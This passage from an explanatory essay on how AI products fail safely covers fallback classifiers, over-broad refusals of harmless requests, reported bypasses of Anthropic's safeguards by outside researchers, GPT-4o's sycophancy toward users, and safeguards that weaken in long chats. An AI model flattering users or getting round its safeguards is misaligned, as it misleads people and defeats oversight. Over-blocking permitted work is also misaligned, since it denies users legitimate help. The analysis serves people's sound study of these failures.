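| Share of flagged requests that are dangerous | 8.7% | 2.4% |

The wide margin stops 40 more dangerous requests than the narrow one but flags 29,970 more harmless ones, or about 749 for each additional dangerous request stopped. Even the narrow margin flags ten times as many harmless requests as dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are so rare.

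A company can justify a wider margin if it falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing. Suppose a refusal costs a harmless user $1 in lost time. Widening the margin is then worthwhile only if a missed dangerous request does more than about $749 of harm on average. If the user instead gets a slightly weaker answer, which costs her 10 cents, the break-even point falls to about $75.

Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes fallbacks on requests Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, and one session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a single flagged request, the classifiers would flag one request in 400.

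The safeguards caught some harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. Anthropic had already said in its launch post that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back for the time being, because it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

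### When a fallback is better than a refusal

Opus 4.8, which answered the requests that fell back from Fable 5, was a strong substitute. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with its fallback ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent comparison of models. Opus 4.8 ranked second, four points behind.

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, show the difference more precisely:

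| Configuration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards off | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, falling back in 20.9% of trials | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If each of those trials had ended in a refusal and scored zero, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, and customers doing this kind of work would have been better off staying with Opus 4.8. With the fallback, Fable 5 kept a small lead over Opus 4.8, but lost about 70% of Mythos 5's advantage. It lost almost none on SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software repairs, scoring 95.0% against 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8.

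This is the best evidence that graceful degradation made the wider release possible. Anthropic could have put the same classifiers on the model and refused every flagged request, but some customers would have ended up with a worse product than the one they already had. It could also have kept the model restricted, as it had in April.

A fallback helps much less when the user needs the ability that the company is withholding. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development because so many requests will go to Opus. A laboratory might prefer a refusal, which makes it obvious that the stronger model didn't work on the problem. Anthropic runs verification programmes for such users, but at launch it had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

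The weaker model may also refuse, in which case the user waits longer and still gets no answer. A false positive can affect more than one reply, because the rest of the conversation stays on Opus. For developers who use fallbacks, the API keeps the switch in place for about an hour.

Anthropic also bills developers for some refusals that come before any output, including those for biology and frontier AI development, to make large-scale probing of its safeguards more expensive. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a billed refusal of a 100,000-token request costs $1, and the fallback answer costs extra. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output. It limits the charge to the categories in which it measures the fewest false positives.

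Fallbacks can also hide false positives from the usual tests. With its classifiers and model switching enabled, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts in one of Anthropic's tests. A harmless prompt that Opus answered would presumably not count as a refusal, so a company could report a very low refusal rate while sending many legitimate requests to a weaker model. Companies should report how often they downgrade harmless requests as well as how often they refuse them.

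### OpenAI's routing and safe completions

OpenAI was already doing something similar with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity capability, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that its automated systems mistake for attacks may go to GPT-5.2 instead. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's guide, adds that the user sees a notice and can report a mistake. OpenAI also offers trusted access so security professionals can do cybersecurity work with fewer interruptions.

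Switching models does not change an agent's permissions. OpenAI separately tells developers to check each sensitive security action against what the customer has authorised, and to fail closed if nobody can review it.

ChatGPT also sends some conversations to a stronger model. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would route sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Someone in distress needs a more careful reply, so a weaker model would be a poor choice.

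OpenAI's "safe completions" method, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, handles risky requests without a second model. Older safety training mostly taught a model to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. Safe-completion training rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the model can name the combinations to avoid and explain first aid without describing how to produce as much gas as possible.

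This keeps the stronger model on the task, so a legitimate user may get a better answer than a weaker model could give. But it relies on the judgement of the model that has the dangerous ability, and an attacker who misleads that model may get the full answer. Anthropic's separate classifiers can catch a request even when the main model has been misled, but they produce more false positives. A company can use both methods. Whichever it uses, users need to know when they are getting less than they asked for.

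### The weakening that users couldn't see

Anthropic originally decided not to tell users when it limited Fable 5's answers on one of the four topics, building frontier AI models. When Fable 5 detected such work, it would still answer, but less well. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the original system card, which described the safeguard as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

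The safeguard modified the model's capabilities while the model ran. In early prototypes, this made its reasoning fail repeatedly. If the failures were milder, a user would see only a worse answer.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

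Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and said that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation. According to Anthropic, a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower, which allowed the company "to ship quickly with very few false positives". Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

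The technical part of that explanation is reasonable. An attacker who sees a notice knows which wording triggered the block and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. But a well-funded rival could probably also detect hidden weakening by giving Fable 5 problems the rival had already solved and comparing the results. A graduate student whose training code performs badly has fewer ways to find out whether the problem is her idea, her code or the safeguard.

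The figure of 0.03% also understates the harm. Any AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had reason to wonder whether the safeguard had weakened it, even though the safeguard never affected the great majority of them. Outside testers had the same problem, since a low score could reflect either the model's ability or the safeguard. With a visible fallback, anyone who sees no notice can rule out the safeguard as the cause, provided they believe Anthropic.

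Hidden weakening isn't graceful degradation, because a user who doesn't know about it can't turn to another tool or a person. The public reaction is good evidence that the hidden weakening damaged trust among AI researchers, but weaker evidence about its effect on customers in general, most of whom never build language models.

Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the new classifiers. By September, it counted frontier AI development among the categories with the fewest false positives. That may be partly because so few people send such requests, but it suggests that a visible safeguard was feasible and mainly needed more time, which Anthropic had saved by hiding the safeguard.

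Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and some critics objected to that as much as to the secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path, because it used its best model for its own frontier research while barring others from doing the same.

Anthropic has given several reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it says it worries about speeding up developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also cited its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and its concern that foreign adversaries could use the model to improve their chips. The first and last reasons are about harm to other people, but the ban on building competing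 systems also protects Anthropic's business. All three justify the same classifier, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered, and the secrecy made it easier to believe that Anthropic was protecting its business.

### The order of 12 June

Two days after that reversal, Fable 5 became unavailable. The account of what happened comes mainly from Anthropic, which said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it received an export-control order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

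The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic later tested other models and said that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws. According to Anthropic, the researchers had got past the blocks only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, and had not reached the model's dangerous abilities.

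If so, the margin worked as intended. But a wide margin has a drawback that the calculation above omits. When a company blocks many harmless requests, a bypass can look like a serious breach even if the answer helps nobody attack anything. Governments and companies had no agreed way to tell harmless bypasses from serious ones. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. A bypass that adds no ability gets the lowest rating regardless of the other factors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, but it is reasonable if the company measures the added ability honestly.

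The safeguards were tested extensively before launch, but the results were less conclusive than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic's launch post said that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, had produced no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of that effort went into a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic had said publicly that perfect resistance was probably impossible, so a partial bypass was to be expected.

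To get the model back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous, its customers got more false positives for little gain in safety. The gain may have been larger if the government knew of a danger it didn't disclose. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which suggests the old ones were not failing badly.

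The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after a gap of two and a half weeks. It had been available for about three days before the gap.

Anthropic had a fallback for risky requests but no partial mode for a legal order about who could use the product. Its classifiers could distinguish a question about malware from one about gardening, but the product couldn't distinguish Americans from foreign nationals. The order covered every use of the model by a foreign national, so sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 wouldn't have satisfied it.

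Limiting access to certain organisations might have worked as a partial mode. On 26 June, before lifting the controls, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. A company could prepare for this by keeping a list of business customers that can verify their own staff. Checking the nationality of the general public would mean collecting identity documents from a huge number of people in case of an order that may never come, which would be expensive and intrusive.

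Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the suspension, so users could choose Opus 4.8 themselves. Software that called Fable 5 by name was more likely to fail. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the API falls back to another model only when a classifier blocks a request, so a call to a suspended model would presumably return an error. Developers who had written their own code to switch models could keep working that Friday evening.

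## Rolling back, stopping and withdrawing a released product

Suspending Fable 5 for every user was about the bluntest step Anthropic could have taken with a released product. A company that has prepared for trouble usually has milder ones:

| Step | What the company needs beforehand | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | A way to give the new version to a chosen share of users, and measurements that would reveal harm | Limits the harm from the first day, but slows the launch |
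| Switching off one feature | A switch that leaves the rest of the product working | Often within minutes |
| Rollback | The old version, enough servers to run it, and stored data that it can still read | About a day for ChatGPT in April 2025 |
| Full withdrawal | Something for users to move to | Hours in an emergency, months if planned |

In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the company looks for problems before giving it to more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. If everyone gets it at once, it harms 50,000 people. If 1% get it first, it harms 500, provided the company notices the problem among those five million users and stops the rollout. A trial on 10,000 users would have about a 37% chance of including no harmed user. Some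 harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may also take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

Rolling back a product restores an earlier version of the software but doesn't undo what the newer version has already done. If a faulty email assistant has sent 2,000 messages, going back to last week's version won't unsend them.

Full withdrawal is hardest on customers who have built their own software on the product. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would end their access to one version of its GPT-4o model in February 2026, according to an item in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

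### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already had to roll back GPT-4o once. On 24 April 2025 it began sending ChatGPT users an update to the model, which was then the default, and everyone had it by the next day. The updated model flattered users, telling one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

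OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

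OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that this version, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to come back each day.

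Some of the people whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behavior told OpenAI that it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If so, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests.

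OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because users would probably rate a model highly whether it had become more helpful or more flattering. A bigger test of the same kind would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, but its release process had none, although its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

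OpenAI watched the early results for two days after the rollout and decided by Sunday to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it started returning users to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because it was trying not to cause new faults. Everyone therefore had the update for about two days before the first repair, and some had it for about four. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users on Thursday and waited until Sunday, when public complaints had made the problem obvious, it could have kept the update from the other 95%. With fewer users, though, the complaints might have come more slowly.

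The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to restore an even earlier version because GG was better at maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which have led to lawsuits. We can't tell from those cases how much GG contributed, since some of the people might have had a crisis anyway. But a company that discovers a new kind of fault should test the old version for it before relying on that version as a fallback.

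OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and even if A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

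Those repairs are sensible, but the incentive that favoured HH remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

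A product can also become less safe without any update. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

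This degradation is uncontrolled because the chatbot keeps answering everything as its protections weaken, without telling the user. Summer Yue's email agent failed in a similar way when it lost her instruction to wait. A product designed to degrade gracefully would do less as the conversation got longer, or add a separate check that doesn't depend on the same model.

OpenAI has since worked on both the model and the product, which now sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users,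 that is 1.2 million people, so even a low failure rate could affect many of them.

Starting a new chat would remove the long history that seems to weaken the safeguards, but it would also remove the warning signs in that history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's solution, the "safety summary", a short note about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious risk arises. With this and related training, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

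Outside tests suggest the problem is fixable but still common. Researchers in New York and London gave five models the same 116-message history, in which a user came to believe that he lived in a computer simulation. The long history made GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro more dangerous, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*, a Russian news report on the study. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to bring the user back to reality as the conversation went on. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models on 677 conversation histories from real users' transcripts and found that longer histories raised the rates of several behaviours linked to delusions.

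A safeguard can also have the opposite weakness of needing too much history before it responds. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT, which is meant to alert parents when a child is in distress. Testers on new accounts talked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. Only much older accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered one.

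### The minimal risk condition

Ending the conversation when a chatbot's safeguards weaken could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, even though it seems cautious. Engineers of self-driving cars have had to think harder about when stopping is safe, because a stopped car still takes up part of the road.

In automated driving, a safe state is called a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or automated system puts the vehicle in to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The right condition depends on the fault and the place. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently with its hazard lights on. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might have to stop at once.

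The definition is less clear about whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic counts. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed separating the condition a car can attain from the one we should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the rest of the car works and the shoulder is free, so the automated driving system has failed.

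Smith wants this floor because the term "minimal risk condition" is otherwise circular. If it means whatever state a car manages to reach, a badly designed car that always stops in its lane meets the standard. He proposes that the car should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system, prevents it. He concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins.

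### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its operations, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

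Waymo (2026) told its state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests rose so far above their usual level that replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary congestion caused some. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

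A shared fallback can run out of capacity quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute from 800 cars. If each car asks once an hour, the staff get about 13 requests a minute and can reply at once. In a blackout, each car might need help after every four minutes of driving. The staff can help each car only once every eight minutes, so it drives for four minutes and then waits for four. At any moment, about 400 cars are blocking the road. Anthropic's advice to developers to reserve capacity on their fallback model addresses the same problem.

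According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

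Waymo also told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. But at about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, though it may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but the cars were designed to wait in the junction.

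Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often, and an alert for sudden rises in requests. The first change weakens a safeguard. Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is good evidence for the junctions where the cars did not request help, but weaker evidence for the harder ones where they did, and where they will now proceed without help more often.

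At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco supervisors wanted firmer commitments than Waymo would give. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and its representative couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Waymo also declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

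### A safe state for a fleet

A single car that is unsure about a dark junction can reasonably wait half a minute for advice, and other drivers can go round it. If hundreds of cars do the same in one part of a city, they block buses, ambulances and each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody would have had to free them in the right order. He suggests that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

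Safety calculations for one car can therefore be misleading for a fleet. If each of 800 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, and the causes are unrelated, usually no more than one will be stuck. But a power cut could stop all 800 at once. A fleet is in a safe state only if its cars leave the roads usable, which means most of them have parked out of the way.

Clearing cars from the streets takes time. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo had detected dark traffic signals as early as noon. If it had begun clearing the area then, its cars would have had emptier roads and faster help, but passengers would have lost their rides sooner, during an outage that might have ended in an hour. A company can settle this trade-off beforehand, for example by deciding to halve the number of cars in any district where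 20 signals are dark.

The plan also has to work if the cars lose contact with the company, because a car that needs outside help to reach the roadside can't get to safety when the network fails. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" affecting at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). An engineering professor quoted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) thought the cause was more likely a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. Baidu hadn't explained the outage when Wang wrote. One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, where he could open the doors but didn't dare get out into the traffic. Police reported no injuries, but online videos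 showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o overnight because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone who has downloaded the weight files can run the model without contacting the developer again, so the developer can't switch off a feature or force an update, and it may not know who has a copy. If 100,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it, 1,000 copies remain, and any of their owners can upload the model again.

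Commenting on the GPT-4o episode for Marketing AI Institute, Paul Roetzer pointed out that an open model can't be rolled back. More precisely, the developer can't make the people and companies running the model go back to an older version, though each of them can choose to. This may not matter much for an accidental fault such as flattery, because most businesses will want the corrected version, but it matters a great deal for a dangerous ability, because people who want to misuse the model will keep the old copy.

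Supporters of open release claim several benefits. Researchers can study the model itself instead of sending it questions through a company's website. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Small firms can adapt it to a language or trade that the developer ignored, and they don't have to pay whatever one supplier charges. Nobody can take the model away from its users either, which makes open weights risky but is also one of the main reasons people want them. A business running an open model would have kept working through the suspension of Fable 5, and one that had tested its software on a particular version could have kept using that version indefinitely.

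Some protections remain for models whose weights are published. Before release, the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, although a determined user may be able to add it back through further training. The developer can also test whether such training removes the safeguards, as the Partnership on AI recommends. It can first offer the model through its own service for a few months, while it can still roll the model back, and publish the weights only after fixing the problems users find. After release, businesses that build on the model can add their own classifiers and permission checks. Websites that host models can take down harmful versions, which makes them harder to find but does not remove existing copies.

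A developer should therefore set a stricter release gate for publishing weights than for launching the same model as a service. If a fault in the service harms 100 people a day and the company rolls it back after four days, it harms about 400 people. If the same fault is in published weights and people go on using them for a year, it harms 36,500. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer would have to make such a fault about 90 times less likely before releasing the weights.

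## Why being first can pay more than being safe

A developer that spends three more months testing a model before publishing its weights gives its rivals three more months to publish theirs first. Any protection that takes time to build has the same effect. How much the delay matters depends on what a company gains by arriving first and on who bears the losses if the product does harm.

### Why companies sold insecure software

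The classic account of this problem is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as missing technology does. His first example is cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

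Software companies had a further reason to neglect security. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, because more companies write add-ons for it and users can exchange files with more colleagues. Economists call this a network effect. The first copy may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing. Customers who have learned the program and stored their work in it find it hard to leave. Anderson argued that these three features tend to produce one dominant firm, which makes entering the market quickly extremely important. He described the resulting attitude as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational in many such markets. Bill Gates's memo putting security ahead of features fits this argument, since it came in 2002, after Windows had become dominant.

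Buyers might have corrected this by paying more for secure products, but they couldn't tell which ones were secure. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect a bad one and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends money on invisible security can't charge more for its product.

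Outside certification might help, but Anderson had seen it go wrong under a European scheme in which vendors chose and paid their own evaluators. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions.

Finally, many of the costs were externalities, meaning they fell on people who had neither made nor bought the product. A computer owner might pay $100 to protect her own machine but was unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon.

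### How much of this applies to AI

Externalities are at least as serious for AI products. The women Grok undressed in pictures had not consented, and the patient whose ambulance waited behind a stalled Waymo car may never have taken a robotaxi.

Buyers can't judge the quality of AI products well either. No ordinary customer will run the thousands of trials it takes to rule out a rare failure. Customers may even prefer the worse product. In OpenAI's A/B test, users liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. A business can judge somewhat better by trying a model on its own work.

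The case for lock-in is more mixed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, lists several advantages for early firms. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. A laboratory with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster. An agent that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. But the paper cites research suggesting that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping.

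How easily customers can switch depends on the product. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can open a rival's app and ask the same question a minute later. A company that has built its own software on one model can usually switch to another, but should repeat its tests first. An email assistant is harder to replace after two years of learning which messages its user ignores.

Network effects look weaker for chatbots than they were for Windows, since a chatbot's answer about painkillers doesn't improve when the neighbours use it too. Shared formats such as the Model Context Protocol also let one tool work with several companies' agents. Each extra copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas every answer from a large model uses computing time. An early lead is therefore probably worth less for a simple chatbot than it was for an operating system, and more for an agent that manages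 someone's work.

### Two firms decide whether to test

An invented example shows why the size of the lead matters. Two firms are about to launch similar AI assistants in a market worth 100. Each can test its product properly or rush it out. If they make the same choice, they launch together and get 50 each. If only one rushes, it launches first and gets 80, leaving 20 for the other. The expected harm is 50 from a rushed product and 10 from a tested one. Each firm bears a share s of the harm its own product causes, through lawsuits, refunds and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest.

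With s = 0.2, a firm pays 10 for the harm from a rushed product and 2 for the harm from a tested one. Its profit is then:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 50 − 2 = 48 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| **Firm rushes** | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Each firm gets more by rushing in both columns, so both rush and get 40 each. If both had tested, each would have got 48, which both would have preferred. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else fares much worse than the firms, since the harm to other people is 80 when both rush and 16 when both test.

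Now let s vary. If the rival tests, testing is better when

50 − 10s > 80 − 50s, which gives 40s > 30, or s > 0.75.

If the rival rushes, testing is better when

20 − 10s > 50 − 50s, which again gives s > 0.75.

The threshold is the same whether the rival rushes or tests, because rushing gains the firm 30 and adds 40 to the harm either way. When s is above 0.75, the firm should test. Measures that raise a company's share of the harm, such as liability law, are attempts to push s above that threshold.

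The threshold depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the lone early firm takes x instead of 80, the threshold is (x − 50)/40. At x = 60 it falls to 0.25, so even modest liability is enough to deter rushing. At x = 95 it is above 1, and a firm would rush even if it had to pay for all the harm its product caused. Whether competition endangers AI safety therefore depends partly on how easily customers can leave.

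The example also assumes that a product does the same harm however many people use it. Suppose instead that harm grows with sales, so that a rushed product causes harm of 1 for each unit of the market it takes and a tested one causes 0.2. If the rival tests, testing is now better when s is above about 0.43, because a rushed product that takes 80 also does harm of 80. If the rival rushes, the threshold is about 0.65. When s is between these thresholds, a firm does best by copying its rival, so two firms will both test if they trust each other and both rush if they don't. This is less bleak than the prisoner's dilemma, since neither firm wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping.

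### A race to build the first AI

In the best-known formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus q, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability q, and otherwise there is a disaster.

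A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes only a few steps. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth q × e to it. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. At the point where gain and loss balance,

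qe/μ = 1/n, so q = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

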